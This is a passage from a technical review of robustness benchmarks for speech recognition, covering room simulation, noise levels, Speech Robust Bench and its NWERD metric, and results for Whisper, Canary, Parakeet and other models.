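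Stated reverberation times also need checking. Maciejewski, Wichern and colleagues (2019), in *WHAMR!*, added simulated reverberation to WHAM!, with stated times of 0.1 to 1 second. *Single-Microphone Speaker Separation and Voice Activity Detection in Noisy and Reverberant Environments* (2024) reports that this range is inaccurate and that the recordings sound less reverberant than it suggests. Its researchers built their own dataset with a different simulator.

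### Simulated and measured rooms

Real rooms contain furniture, uneven surfaces and odd corners that a simulated box leaves out. In 2017 Ko, Peddinti and colleagues, in *A Study on Data Augmentation of Reverberant Speech for Robust Speech Recognition*, asked whether this matters for training. They simulated distant speech as

x_r[t] = x[t] ∗ h_s[t] + Σᵢ nᵢ[t] ∗ hᵢ[t] + d[t]

where ∗ stands for convolution. The first term is the speech x with the RIR for the speaker's position. The second adds noises such as a door or a telephone, each with an RIR for its own position in the room. The last term, d, is background noise that comes from all directions.

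For each training recording, the program picked a room at random, then positions within it, noises, and a signal-to-noise ratio of 20, 15, 10, 5 or 0 dB. The team had 325 measured room impulse responses and generated 20,000 simulated ones for each of three ranges of room size. They trained recognisers on 300 hours of telephone speech with different additions, and tested them on ASpIRE, which contains real recordings from distant microphones.

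| Training data | WER on ASpIRE (%) |
|---|---|
| Clean speech only | 56.3 |
| Clean speech and simulated rooms (medium size) | 40.4 |
| Clean speech and measured rooms | 38.6 |
| Clean speech, simulated rooms and positioned noises | 34.9 |
| Clean speech, measured rooms and positioned noises | 34.7 |

Training with measured room impulse responses (RIRs) instead of simulated ones lowered the error rate by 1.8 points, but by only 0.2 once the training data included noises with positions in the room. Adding those noises to the simulated rooms lowered the error rate by 5.5 points, about three times as much as switching to measured RIRs alone.

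This result comes from comparing training data, with every recogniser evaluated on the same real test data, so it doesn't show that simulated rooms are suitable for testing, although researchers sometimes treat it as general support for them. Simulated echo could be good enough for training and still rank finished recognisers in the wrong order. The recognisers are also of a kind that is now obsolete. The RIRs are still in use. OpenSLR, a site for speech data, distributes the measured and simulated sets together, and Shah and colleagues use them in their suite.

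### Whisper-RIR-Mega

*Whisper-RIR-Mega* (Goswami, 2026), a more recent room test, compares five sizes of Whisper. It pairs 2,000 recordings from clean LibriSpeech with one RIR each, balances the selection by RT60, and uses 1,600 of the pairs for the test, with no added noise. The table gives the published figures in per cent.

| Whisper model | "WER", clean | "WER", echoing | CER, clean | CER, echoing | Rise in CER (points) |
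|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 54.88 | 70.38 | 3.72 | 7.52 | 3.80 |
| Base | 46.50 | 57.94 | 3.08 | 4.88 | 1.80 |
| Small | 35.88 | 43.31 | 2.05 | 3.04 | 0.99 |
| Medium | 30.06 | 36.00 | 1.90 | 2.38 | 0.48 |
| Large-v3 | 29.00 | 31.31 | 3.07 | 4.51 | 1.44 |

The columns headed "WER" probably show the share of recordings with at least one error, and almost certainly don't show word error rate. A recogniser that gets 3% of characters wrong can't plausibly get 29% of words wrong, and the small model had a WER of only 5.20% on similar clean recordings in *RIR-Mega-Speech*. All ten values are also whole multiples of 1/1,600, allowing for rounding.

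This changes the main conclusion that larger models always lose less to echo. The medium model's CER rises least, and large-v3's rises three times as much. If the "WER" columns do count recordings, echo caused errors in only 37 more of them for large-v3, so its increase in CER probably comes from long errors in a few recordings, such as repeated or missing passages. *Whisper-RIR-Mega* also describes its RIRs as real, although they come from a collection of entirely simulated rooms.

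From the tiny to the medium model, both measures still improve with size. The paired design also made the problem easy to find, because anyone can compare the clean scores with earlier results on the same recordings.

### What mild noise hides

In 2022, Radford and colleagues added white noise and pub noise to clean LibriSpeech recordings and compared Whisper with 14 other models whose training data included LibriSpeech. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 dB, where the noise is barely audible, many of these models beat Whisper. As the noise increased, their error rates rose faster than Whisper's, and in pub noise below 10 dB Whisper beat all of them. A test at 40 dB alone would therefore not have identified the best model for use in a noisy pub.

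Training can produce the same reversal. *ASR Under Noise* (2025) tested Whisper models on Javanese and Sundanese at nine SNRs from −20 to 20 dB. On clean Javanese speech, the tiny model had a WER of 60.4% after training on clean recordings and 65.1% after training with noise. The two versions were about a point apart at 10 dB, and at 0 dB the noise-trained version had the lower WER, 90.9% compared with 101.5%.

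The most extreme noise levels were less useful. The version trained on clean speech had a WER of 148.9% at −10 dB but only 121.8% at −20 dB, where the noise has ten times the amplitude of the speech. The drop probably reflects fewer invented words rather than better recognition, so WER stops tracking difficulty once almost nothing is recognisable.

Current systems differ just as much in heavy noise. *Mega-ASR* (Xie, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 existing systems on NOIZEUS, a set of about 1,000 noisy recordings at four SNRs. The table shows WERs (%) for seven of them.

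| System | 15 dB | 10 dB | 5 dB | 0 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR | 1.96 | 3.41 | 8.47 | 23.97 |
| Doubao-LLM ASR | 2.87 | 4.96 | 9.51 | 25.78 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 2.17 | 3.93 | 12.55 | 34.71 |
| Parakeet v3 | 3.15 | 5.99 | 14.67 | 38.95 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.88 | 3.20 | 17.72 | 54.91 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.52 | 18.49 | 24.48 | 55.78 |
| GPT-4o-transcribe | 2.64 | 6.15 | 20.56 | 62.40 |

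At 15 dB, the WERs of GPT-4o-transcribe and Qwen3-ASR are 0.7 points apart, so someone choosing between them might reasonably decide on price. At 0 dB, the gap is 38 points. Qwen2.5-Omni has the lowest WER of the 11 systems at 15 dB but ranks ninth at 0 dB.

With only about 250 recordings per level, a one-point difference at 15 dB may reflect just a few words, but the differences at 0 dB are too large to explain that way. Xie and colleagues' own model did even better, at 19.80%, but its score is less independent than the others because they had used NOIZEUS at 0 dB to compare ways of setting the difficulty of its training data.

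### Replaying known speech in real rooms

A room test can use real acoustics and still control the conditions. Richey, Barrios and colleagues (2018), in *Voices Obscured in Complex Environmental Settings (VOICES) corpus*, played 15 hours of LibriSpeech through a loudspeaker in two furnished rooms and recorded it with 12 microphones. The microphones were on tables, across the room, on the ceiling and behind obstacles. The loudspeaker turned ten degrees every hour to imitate a person moving their head. In separate sessions, other loudspeakers played television sound, music or a babble of voices, or stayed silent.

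The transcripts, the original audio and the position of every microphone are known, and the echo is real. In the smaller room, distance and echo alone roughly doubled an in-house recogniser's WER, from 9.3% on the original audio to 19.0% on the room recordings without added noise. Television noise raised it to 27.6%, music to 29.3% and babble to 33.0%. The speech is still a recorded reading, so the Lombard effect is missing here too.

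Xie and colleagues report results for the later, four-room version of VOiCES. Whisper large-v3 had WERs of 2.85% and 2.97% in the first two rooms, 25.68% in the third and 15.65% in the fourth. Doubao-LLM ASR ranked tenth of the 11 existing systems in the first room, with a WER of 4.86%. It ranked first in the third and fourth rooms, with 17.23% and 7.85%. As on NOIZEUS, rankings in the easy conditions were a poor guide to rankings in the hard ones.

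The cause is less clear than on NOIZEUS. Richey and colleagues planned to add both new rooms and more challenging noise in the second phase of recording, so a score for the third room may reflect either change. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to break the results down by noise and microphone as well as by room.

### Narrow coverage and the specialists' reply

Most of these tests cover one or two factors. Xie and colleagues list seven kinds of degradation: noise, distance, obstruction, echo, recording equipment, electronic distortion and gaps in transmission. By their count, NOIZEUS and CHiME-4 cover only noise. VOiCES covers five of the seven, the most of the six earlier datasets they compare. None of the six includes gaps in transmission.

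Shah and colleagues object that narrow tests leave developers to assemble a full set themselves, and that developers then choose different tests, so their results can't be compared. Even noise tests of the same model, Whisper, differ. Radford and colleagues start at 40 dB with white noise and pub noise. *Whisper-AT* (2023) treats speech at 20 dB as clean and compares it with speech at −10 dB under everyday sounds from the ESC-50 collection. Yet in *ASR Under Noise*, noise at 20 dB raised the tiny model's WER on Javanese by 2.8 points.

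Shah and colleagues also find that existing benchmarks largely omit sound effects, computer-generated speech and adversarial perturbations. The Aurora plan included sampling rate and compression, but later specialised tests have mainly covered noise and rooms, so a recogniser could do well on all of them and still fail on a speeded-up video.

Specialists can reply that a suite covering everything thinly loses the depth that makes a test useful. Shah and colleagues' suite, for example, takes environmental noise from four collections, including MUSAN and WHAM!, but adds it only at signal-to-noise ratios of 10, 20, 30 and 40 dB. On NOIZEUS, GPT-4o-transcribe and Qwen3-ASR were less than three points apart at 10 dB, and the large gap appeared at 5 and 0 dB. The two tests use different noises, so their levels may not correspond exactly, but a suite that stops at 10 dB could easily miss a failure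 of this size. The lowest ratio in Shah and colleagues' suite is also well above the −6 to 3 dB that Wichern and colleagues measured in real cafés and bars.

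## The case for one broad perturbation suite

Speech Robust Bench, which Shah and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, tests a recogniser on noise, echoing rooms, sound effects, accents, meetings and adversarial perturbations. It covers each in less depth than a specialised test, but every developer uses the same recordings, levels and scoring, and the suite can expose weaknesses that a developer would not have thought to test for.

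### The image benchmark behind it

The design comes from image recognition. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of corruption, each at five severity levels, to the validation images of ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. The corruptions cover noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression. A fixed set stops researchers from choosing corruptions that suit their own model. Hendrycks and Dietterich also discouraged training on them, because they wanted to measure how well a model handles corruptions it has not seen.

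Some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for example, usually hides an object more than a change in brightness does. To adjust for this, the benchmark divides a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network:

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

E(s, c) is the error rate under corruption c at severity s. The overall score is the mean over the 15 corruptions, in per cent. ResNet-50, a later network than AlexNet, scores 66 on fog and 89 on frosted-glass blur, so it makes about two-thirds as many errors as AlexNet on fog but nearly as many on frosted-glass blur.

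A model that is more accurate on clean images can do worse on corrupted ones. VGG-19 misclassifies 27.6% of clean images, compared with 30.2% for ResNet-18, but its corruption score is worse (88.9 against 84.7, where lower is better).

A good corruption score can also mean only that a model makes fewer errors on all images. A second measure therefore subtracts the clean error rate first:

Relative CE(c) = Σₛ [E(s, c) − E_clean] / Σₛ [E_AlexNet(s, c) − E_AlexNet,clean]

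Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet by this measure. The newer networks did better on corrupted images mainly because they were better at recognising images in general.

The first version of the speech suite followed this method closely. Shah and colleagues divided each recogniser's WER by that of DeepSpeech, an older recogniser they used as the baseline, as AlexNet had been for images. They also measured how much the WER varied when they repeated a test with fresh random noise. This was similar to a companion image benchmark, which measured whether predictions stayed stable under small changes. The final version drops the stability measure and replaces DeepSpeech with an estimate of sound quality.

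### Six categories and 114 scenarios

The suite combines real recordings with simulated degradation, because accents and conversation are difficult to simulate. It has six categories:

- Clean speech comes from LibriSpeech, TED-LIUM and Spanish audiobooks. It provides the baseline and the material for the simulated degradations.
- Social gatherings are real recordings from CHiME-6 and AMI, with near and distant microphones.
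- Speech variations are accented speech from Common Voice and computer-generated speech.
- Environmental effects are added noise, music, background voices and room echo.
- Digital augmentations are filters, lower sampling rates, white noise and effects such as changes of speed or pitch.
- Adversarial attacks are perturbations computed either for a single recording or to work on any recording.

Shah and colleagues tried to limit other sources of difficulty in the real recordings. For the English accent test, they kept 640 Common Voice clips with high estimated sound quality and an accent label other than American. About a quarter of these speakers have South Asian accents and another quarter have British ones. From the social recordings, they removed clips of fewer than three words, which are often fillers.

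The total of 114 counts each severity level separately, as ImageNet-C's total of 75 does. The suite has 25 kinds of ordinary perturbation, counting each of its four noise collections once, and two kinds of attack. At four levels each, these 27 kinds make 108. The other six are presumably conditions without levels, such as accents and distant microphones. Shah and colleagues call all 114 "input perturbations" in their conference abstract, but the paper's word, "scenarios", fits better if real meetings are among them.

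| Perturbation | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White noise, environmental noise, music or voices (SNR, dB) | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Simulated room (average RT60, seconds) | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 1.33 |
| Measured room (average SRMR) | 9.1 | 7.1 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Echo (delay, milliseconds) | 125 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Bass boost (dB) | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Treble boost (dB) | 10 | 23 | 36 | 50 |
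| Faster tempo or speed | 1.25× | 1.5× | 1.75× | 2× |
| Slower tempo or speed | 0.875× | 0.75× | 0.625× | 0.5× |
| Pitch up or down (octaves) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Phaser (decay) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Chorus (delay, milliseconds) | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| Tremolo (depth, %) | 50 | 66 | 83 | 100 |
| Resampling | 0.75× | 0.5× | 0.25× | 0.125× |
| Gain | 10× | 20× | 30× | 40× |
| Low-pass filter (cut-off, Hz) | 4,000 | 2,833 | 1,666 | 500 |
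| High-pass filter (cut-off, Hz) | 500 | 1,333 | 2,166 | 3,000 |
| Adversarial attacks (SNR, dB) | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |

SRMR, the speech-to-reverberation modulation energy ratio, falls as echo becomes stronger. Changing the speed also changes the pitch, but changing the tempo does not. Raising the gain tenfold cuts off the peaks of loud passages because they exceed the maximum the file can hold. Some of the top levels are extreme. Resampling 16 kHz audio to an eighth of its rate removes everything above 1 kHz, leaving much less than a telephone line carries. Double speed, however, is familiar to people who speed up podcasts.

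Most of the filter cut-offs published in the paper are in kilohertz when they should be in hertz. A low-pass filter at 2,833 kHz, for example, would have no effect on speech sampled at 16 kHz, which contains nothing above 8 kHz.

The discrepancy in the noise levels matters more. The main text lists environmental noise at 10, 20, 30 and 40 dB, but the severity table lists 0, 10, 20 and 30 dB. The attacks run from 10 to 40 dB in both places, so the main text may repeat their range by mistake. If the table is right, the suite reaches 0 dB, where current systems differed most on NOIZEUS. Even then, it omits the noisier part of the range that Wichern and colleagues measured in cafés and bars. Anyone comparing new results with the published ones should check the levels in the released code.

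The suite applies the simulated perturbations one at a time. Only the real recordings combine several kinds of degradation, such as distance, echo and background speech.

Test files are available on Hugging Face in *speech_robust_bench_public*, a dataset from the account mshah1. By March 2025 it contained about 280,000 altered versions of LibriSpeech recordings, roughly 107 for each original, along with altered versions of Spanish, French and German audiobooks. It doesn't include the attacks, which users must compute for each recogniser. It also omits the altered TED talks, because TED-LIUM's licence forbids distributing them. The published English averages use both LibriSpeech and TED-LIUM, so reproducing them also requires running the code.

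### WERD and NWERD

For each scenario, Shah and colleagues calculate

WERD = WER on degraded speech − WER on clean speech

For simulated degradation, WERD is the WER on the degraded recordings minus the WER on the clean versions of the same recordings. Recordings of accented speech and social gatherings have no clean version, so the suite subtracts the WER on LibriSpeech or, for Spanish, on the Spanish audiobooks. WERD for these scenarios therefore also includes the effects of differences in vocabulary, speaking style and microphones.

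To average over scenarios of unequal difficulty, Shah and colleagues divide by an estimate of how bad the recording sounds:

NWERD = 100 × WERD / D

D comes from two programs, PESQ and DNSMOS, that predict how listeners would rate the quality of a recording. PESQ compares the degraded recording with the original. DNSMOS is a neural network that scores a recording without the original. Shah and colleagues reverse the scores so that higher means worse, then rescale them to a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 25. Clean speech has a D of 23.1, and the worst speech, distant CHiME-6 recordings, has a D of 102.2.

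Errors on good-sounding audio thus count for more than errors on audio that people would also find unpleasant. This can reverse which dataset looks harder, as it does for Whisper large-v2's near-microphone results. Its WERD is 15.9 points on AMI and 21.6 on the dinner parties in CHiME-6, but the AMI recordings sound better, with a D of 37.3 compared with 80.1. After dividing by D, the NWERD is 42.6 on AMI and 27.0 on CHiME-6.

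The most extreme result is Canary's on accented Spanish. Canary, an encoder-decoder model from NVIDIA, has a WER of 3.2% on Spanish audiobooks and a WERD of 205 points on accented Spanish, which implies a WER of about 208%. The accented recordings sound clean, with a D of 29.3, so

NWERD = 100 × 205 / 29.3 ≈ 700

Whisper large-v2's WERD on the same recordings is 2.0, and its NWERD is 6.8.

Misheard words alone can't explain Canary's WER of 208%. Canary must have added at least 108 words for every 100 that people spoke. It may have repeated itself, hallucinated or failed in some other way on part of the recordings. These errors would matter to a user. Shah and colleagues call them a weakness on accents, but they don't show much about how well Canary distinguishes Spanish accents.

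The weighting then magnifies the effect of the accent category. Canary's average over the seven Spanish categories is 120.3, the worst of six models, but without the accent category it would be 23.7, second only to Whisper large-v2. Reporting only the average would hide that this one category is responsible for Canary's low ranking.

### How far the weights can be trusted

PESQ and DNSMOS disagree about some common changes. After a shift of a quarter of an octave upwards, PESQ gives a rescaled score of 85.9 and DNSMOS gives 33.7. In the preprint by Shah and colleagues, the scores are 85.7 and 32.2. The suite uses a combined score of 58.9. If the shift raised a recogniser's WER by ten points, the NWERD would depend on the quality model as follows:

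| Quality model | D | NWERD for a ten-point rise |
|---|---|---|
| PESQ only | 85.9 | 11.6 |
| Both, as published | 58.9 | 17.0 |
| DNSMOS only | 33.7 | 29.7 |

PESQ also scores this shift almost the same as a full-octave shift, which gets 86.4. Because PESQ compares the recording with the original, it treats even a mild shift as severe damage, although a listener would easily understand the words. PESQ has the same problem with computer-generated English, which it scores at 83.6 because a different voice is reading with different timing. DNSMOS scores the same speech at 17.1, better than the clean recordings.

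The standard behind PESQ is also obsolete. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) deleted its *Perceptual evaluation of speech quality (PESQ)* (2001) in January 2024, a year before the suite's final publication, and refers users to a successor. When proposing the deletion, the ITU said that PESQ was designed for narrow-band telephone speech and is unreliable when modern calls stretch the timing or adjust the gain. The suite deliberately changes both, more drastically than a telephone network would.

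Dividing by the rescaled scores would still be a problem if PESQ were replaced. The scores have no natural zero, because their mean of 50 is an arbitrary choice. A perturbation one standard deviation milder than average has a D of 25, and one that is a standard deviation harsher has a D of 75, so an error under the milder one counts three times as much. If the mean were 100, the values would be 75 and 125, and the error under the milder one would count only 1.67 times as much. The averages could then rank the recognisers differently, even with the same recordings and transcripts.

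With the published scores, a one-point rise under the mildest treble boost adds 8.1 to NWERD, while the same rise under the strongest tremolo adds 1.0. At least one weight also looks like a mistake. White noise has a D of 82.7 at the strongest level, lower than the 91.7 at the level below. The preprint lists 100.9 for the strongest level, which is more plausible.

AlexNet's errors depend on one old model, but they measure difficulty at the task itself, on a scale with a true zero. Sound quality is a less direct measure of difficulty, because a recording can sound strange and still be easy to understand. The raw WERD for each perturbation avoids these problems and is the safer figure for most purposes.

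### Results by category

The table shows the English results for five of the models, with WER for clean speech and NWERD for everything else. One of the two Parakeet models is a transducer, and the other uses CTC. The wav2vec 2.0 model is the large, self-trained version, which was trained partly on transcripts from an earlier model.

| Category | Whisper large-v2 | Parakeet transducer 1.1B | Parakeet CTC 1.1B | Canary 1B | wav2vec 2.0 |
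|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean speech (WER, %) | 8.0 | 5.9 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 7.7 |
| Accents | 11.2 | 11.6 | 16.9 | 13.9 | 41.0 |
| Audio processing | 12.7 | 8.7 | 10.3 | 18.2 | 30.7 |
| Environmental noise | 3.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 13.1 |
| White noise | 2.9 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 17.6 |
| Special effects | 2.8 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 15.0 | 20.3 |
| Social, distant microphone | 40.9 | 48.3 | 44.6 | 45.7 | 69.5 |
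| Social, near microphone | 34.9 | 39.8 | 35.0 | 36.7 | 67.6 |
| Room acoustics | 4.5 | 11.8 | 13.5 | 15.3 | 26.3 |
| Computer-generated speech | 4.4 | 3.0 | 5.9 | 5.7 | 15.2 |
| Average NWERD | 13.0 | 15.0 | 15.9 | 17.5 | 33.5 |

Whisper large-v2 has the lowest average, despite having the highest clean-speech WER of the five. Its advantage is greatest in special effects and room acoustics, while the Parakeet transducer does better on audio processing, white noise and computer-generated speech. Canary led the Open ASR Leaderboard at the time, but it ranks fifth on average among the English models in the main comparison, behind Whisper medium. The wav2vec 2.0 model is far behind in every category, including accents and distant speech, which any public service would encounter.

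The average weights the nine categories equally, but the two social categories have much higher scores than the rest and account for 65% of Whisper's total. Most of the leading model's score therefore comes from real recordings in two datasets, even though the suite is known for its large collection of simulated perturbations. Dividing by sound quality also understates the effect of microphone distance. Averaged over AMI and CHiME-6, Whisper's WERD is about 39 points for distant microphones and 19 for near ones, while its NWERDs are 40.9 and 34.9.

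Special effects and room acoustics account for more than half of the gap between Canary and Whisper. Shah and colleagues found that Canary was especially sensitive to echo, measured room acoustics, and changes in speed and pitch. They infer that Whisper's training data included music, film soundtracks and speech from many kinds of rooms. This is plausible, but OpenAI has not released the data.

A user who never applies special effects or audio processing might want to leave out those two categories. Averaged over the other seven, Whisper scores 14.6 and the three NVIDIA models score between 17.2 and 17.8. Whisper still leads, but the gaps between the NVIDIA models become so small that their order is almost random.

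WERD also measures something different from accuracy. On accented English, Whisper large-v2 has a WERD of 3.7, lower than the Parakeet transducer's 3.8 and Canary's 4.6. Adding back each model's WER on clean LibriSpeech gives Whisper the highest error rate of the three, at 7.6%, compared with 6.3% for Canary and 5.4% for Parakeet. Hendrycks and Dietterich drew the same distinction with their two image scores.

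Neither comparison is fully fair. The suite's light text normalisation probably penalises Whisper for harmless differences in style. Subtracting the clean WER removes much of that penalty but also hides real mistakes on clean speech. Someone who wants the fewest errors on accented English should look at the total WER after better text normalisation.

### Model size, training data and architecture

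Shah and colleagues compared the models' robustness with their size and training, and found that larger models were generally more robust. The clearest evidence comes from Whisper, whose multilingual models were all trained on the same 680,000 hours of audio. The table shows their average degradation on altered LibriSpeech.

| Whisper model | Parameters (millions) | Average degradation |
|---|---|---|
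| Tiny | 39 | 26.2 |
| Base | 74 | 19.8 |
| Small | 244 | 9.2 |
| Medium | 769 | 6.0 |
| Large-v2 | 1,550 | 3.5 |

Parakeet and wav2vec 2.0 show the same pattern, but HuBERT, a family related to wav2vec 2.0, does not. Its 317-million-parameter model averages 10.6, and the version three times as large averages 13.2. Whisper large-v3 was a similar exception in Goswami's room tests.

Across all the models, the amount of training data had only a minor influence on robustness. Whisper tiny does worse than a large wav2vec 2.0 model trained on 960 hours of audio. Shah and colleagues note that this somewhat contradicts the prevailing view that more data makes a recogniser robust.

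The comparison can't support a strong conclusion about how much the amount of training data matters, because most of the models had at least 55,000 hours of audio, and the totals mix transcribed with untranscribed speech. In Radford and colleagues' experiment, most of the benefit of extra data came by about that point. The difference is large when the suite includes a model with much less data. The wav2vec 2.0 model trained on 960 hours averages 18.9 on altered LibriSpeech, while the self-trained version, the same size but with 60,000 hours, averages 12.6. Some of the improvement may come from self-training, which Shah and colleagues also associate with robustness.

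The evidence on architecture is weaker. Transducers did better than CTC and encoder-decoder models on ordinary perturbations, but the models also differ in size and training data. The two 1.1B Parakeet models are the best-matched pair, and the transducer's average is only 0.9 points better. CTC does better on both kinds of social recording. Of two models from the SpeechBrain toolkit, the encoder-decoder model does better on altered LibriSpeech, averaging 12.2 to the transducer's 13.5. *CARB* (2026), a dataset for testing accents, response length and context, uses the same two Parakeet models and a third with the same size and training data. Such comparisons can isolate the effect of architecture far better than an average over unrelated models.

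### Differences by language and gender

According to Shah and colleagues, Whisper loses more accuracy on Spanish than on English under almost every kind of perturbation, while Canary and MMS, a multilingual model from Meta, have similar losses in some categories. Under environmental noise, both leading models have a gap between the two languages. Whisper large-v2 scores 2.0 on English audiobooks and 7.4 on Spanish ones, and Canary scores 3.0 and 9.6.

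The room acoustics scores are inconsistent. In the main results, Whisper does slightly worse in Spanish (5.5) than in English (4.5). In the appendix, it does better in Spanish (2.0) than on either English dataset (3.0 and 4.0). Canary's Spanish score is 36.3 in one table and 10.9 in the other. The published sound-quality weights can't explain a difference that large, and neither can averaging, because there is only one set of Spanish audiobooks. Until someone recalculates the scores, they are not a reliable basis for comparing the two languages.

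For gender, the suite uses the logarithm of a ratio:

log WER ratio = log₂ (WER for women / WER for men)

A value of 0 means equal error rates, and 1 means women's WER is twice men's. On average, the models did worse for women on LibriSpeech and the Spanish audiobooks, and worse for men on TED-LIUM, Common Voice and AMI. The largest gap was in Spanish, especially with Canary.

The results don't show a general bias against men or women, because the direction of the gap changes with the dataset. There are also few speakers. TED-LIUM's test portion has ten men and six women, AMI's has eight of each, and the Spanish audiobooks have ten of each, so one or two hard-to-recognise voices could determine the result.

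The ratio doesn't measure robustness by itself, either. If noise raises women's WER from 4% to 8% and men's from 2% to 6%, both rise by four points, but the log ratio falls from 1 to 0.42, which makes the recogniser look fairer under noise. Comparing WERD for the two groups would show more directly whether noise affects one more than the other.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the suite may not cover every real situation, and that results for English and Spanish may not apply to other languages and dialects. They say they tested only those two languages, although the appendix also has some results for French and German audiobooks. The scripts can apply the simulated perturbations to any speech dataset, so a team working in Hindi or Yoruba could build its own version if it has clean recordings and accurate transcripts.

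### Newer recognisers and stronger noise

Newer versions have replaced the leading models in these results. Whisper large-v3 succeeded large-v2, and NVIDIA has released new Canary and Parakeet models. Nobody seems to have published results for these successors on the full suite, so the 2025 results are better evidence about the method than about which recogniser to choose today.

NVIDIA did test two of its newer models on one of the factors. *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (2025) reports their WERs on clean LibriSpeech with music and noise from MUSAN added at seven levels.

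| SNR (dB) | Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3 (WER, %) | Canary-1B-v2 (WER, %) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.92 | 2.18 |
| 50 | 1.92 | 2.16 |
| 25 | 1.96 | 2.01 |
| 10 | 2.15 | 2.29 |
| 5 | 2.62 | 2.80 |
| 0 | 4.82 | 5.08 |
| −5 | 12.21 | 19.38 |

At 10 dB, Parakeet and Canary each lose no more than a quarter of a point. At 0 dB, the strongest noise in the suite's severity table, both have a WERD of 2.90. They separate only at −5 dB, where Parakeet's WERD is 10.3 and Canary's is 17.2. A suite needs severity levels hard enough to distinguish current models, and 0 dB is too easy for these two.

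Canary's WER was slightly lower at 25 dB than at 100 dB. NVIDIA's researchers suggest that a little background noise helps because the training data included noisy YouTube videos and parliamentary speeches with interpreters in the background. A difference of 0.17 points is weak evidence that noise helps, but the training data probably explains why mild noise causes so little harm.

*LAION-C* (2025) reports that image-recognition scores on ImageNet-era robustness tests are levelling off, and that large collections of web images already contain blur, compression damage and most of the other corruptions in ImageNet-C. It is therefore unclear whether newer models handle unfamiliar corruptions better or have just trained on the ones in the benchmark. *LAION-C* replaces these with six new distortions that web images are unlikely to contain and that are difficult for current models. Web audio also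 contains plenty of traffic noise, music and speeded-up voices, so if a speech recogniser trained on web audio has a low WERD on these perturbations, that does not guarantee it can handle a new one.

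## Whether a high error rate can be traced to its cause

A developer whose recogniser has a WER of 30% on Common Voice knows that something is wrong but not what to fix. The volunteers' recordings contain hiss from cheap equipment, background noise and non-native pronunciation. Shah and colleagues point out that nobody controlled these factors or fully knows how much of each there is, which is one of their main reasons for testing each degradation separately. Tay, Ma and colleagues make the same case for voice assistants in *Back to Basics* (2026).

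### How datasets differ

The five public datasets that Likhomanenko and colleagues used to compare training sets differ in several ways at once. The last column of the table shows perplexity, which measures how hard the text is to predict. A perplexity of 150 means that predicting each word is as hard for a language model as choosing among 150 equally likely words.

| Dataset | Original sampling rate | Speech | Average test recording | Perplexity (general web language model) |
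|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSJ | 16 kHz | Read | 7.6 s, 17 words | 285 |
| TED-LIUM | 16 kHz | Talks | 8.1 s, 24 words | 136 |
| Common Voice | 48 kHz | Read | 5.8 s, 9 words | 157 |
| LibriSpeech | 16 kHz | Read | 7.0 s, 19 words | 244–249 |
| Switchboard and CallHome | 8 kHz | Conversation | 2.1 s, 8 words | 153–199 |

Going from LibriSpeech to Common Voice halves the length of the sentences and changes the text, the speakers and the microphones. Any of these could raise the WER.

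Even an experiment on a single dataset can leave the cause of errors unclear. Likhomanenko and colleagues' joint model had a WER of 13.2% on Common Voice without a language model. Adding one trained on web text cut the WER on the same recordings to 9.4%, a reduction of more than a quarter. A language model helps with both unfamiliar wording and words blurred by noise, so the improvement doesn't show whether the text or the sound was the problem.

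Some errors lie in the reference transcript. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) separates misrecognised sounds from unusual spellings, wrongly joined or split words, and references containing text that nobody spoke. These need different remedies, because more training can't reliably correct for a bad reference and better text normalisation doesn't improve the recognition of sounds.

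Controlled tests also have bad references. Goswami listened to eight of the recordings with the highest WERs in the echo test, and two had references with hesitations or partial words that are hard to recognise even in clean audio. Ranking the recordings by the rise in WER over their clean versions would have avoided much of this problem, because a bad reference raises the WER of both versions.

### Two recognisers with the same average

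Suppose that half the words in a test set come from quiet recordings, 30% from noisy ones and 20% from reverberant ones, and that two recognisers have these results:

| Condition | Share of words | WER of A (%) | WER of B (%) | A's contribution (points) | B's contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 50% | 4 | 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Noisy | 30% | 6 | 30 | 1.8 | 9.0 |
| Reverberant | 20% | 46 | 10 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
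| All | 100% | | | 13.0 | 13.0 |

A developer can't tell from the average WER alone whether to work on reverberant or noisy speech. Systems A and B both have an average WER of 13%. Halving A's errors on reverberant speech would lower its average to 8.4%, while halving its errors on noisy speech would lower it only to 12.1%. For B, halving the errors on noisy speech would lower the average to 8.5%, and halving those on reverberant speech would lower it to 12.0%.

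The tie also depends on the mix of recordings. If 20% of the words were noisy and 30% reverberant, A would have a WER of 17% and B 11%. Someone could then call B more robust, although neither recogniser has changed.

The recordings here are not individually labelled, though real recordings can be labelled just as simulated ones can. Isolating the effect of noise is harder, because a real recording labelled "noisy" may also differ from the quiet ones in speaker, room and vocabulary.

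### An improvement that the average hid

In a real example, Likhomanenko and colleagues trained their joint model further on the same public datasets, adding noise with a probability of 40% and room echo with a probability of 20%. The noise came from a large collection of everyday sounds, at SNRs between 0 and 40 dB. The table compares WERs in per cent without a language model.

| Test recordings | Joint model | After noise and echo training |
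|---|---|---|
| Mean of the public datasets | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Switchboard | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| In-house video, "clean" | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| In-house video, "noisy" | 22.4 | 21.5 |
| In-house video, "extreme" | 32.9 | 32.7 |
| CHiME-6 dinner parties | 56.9 | 51.7 |

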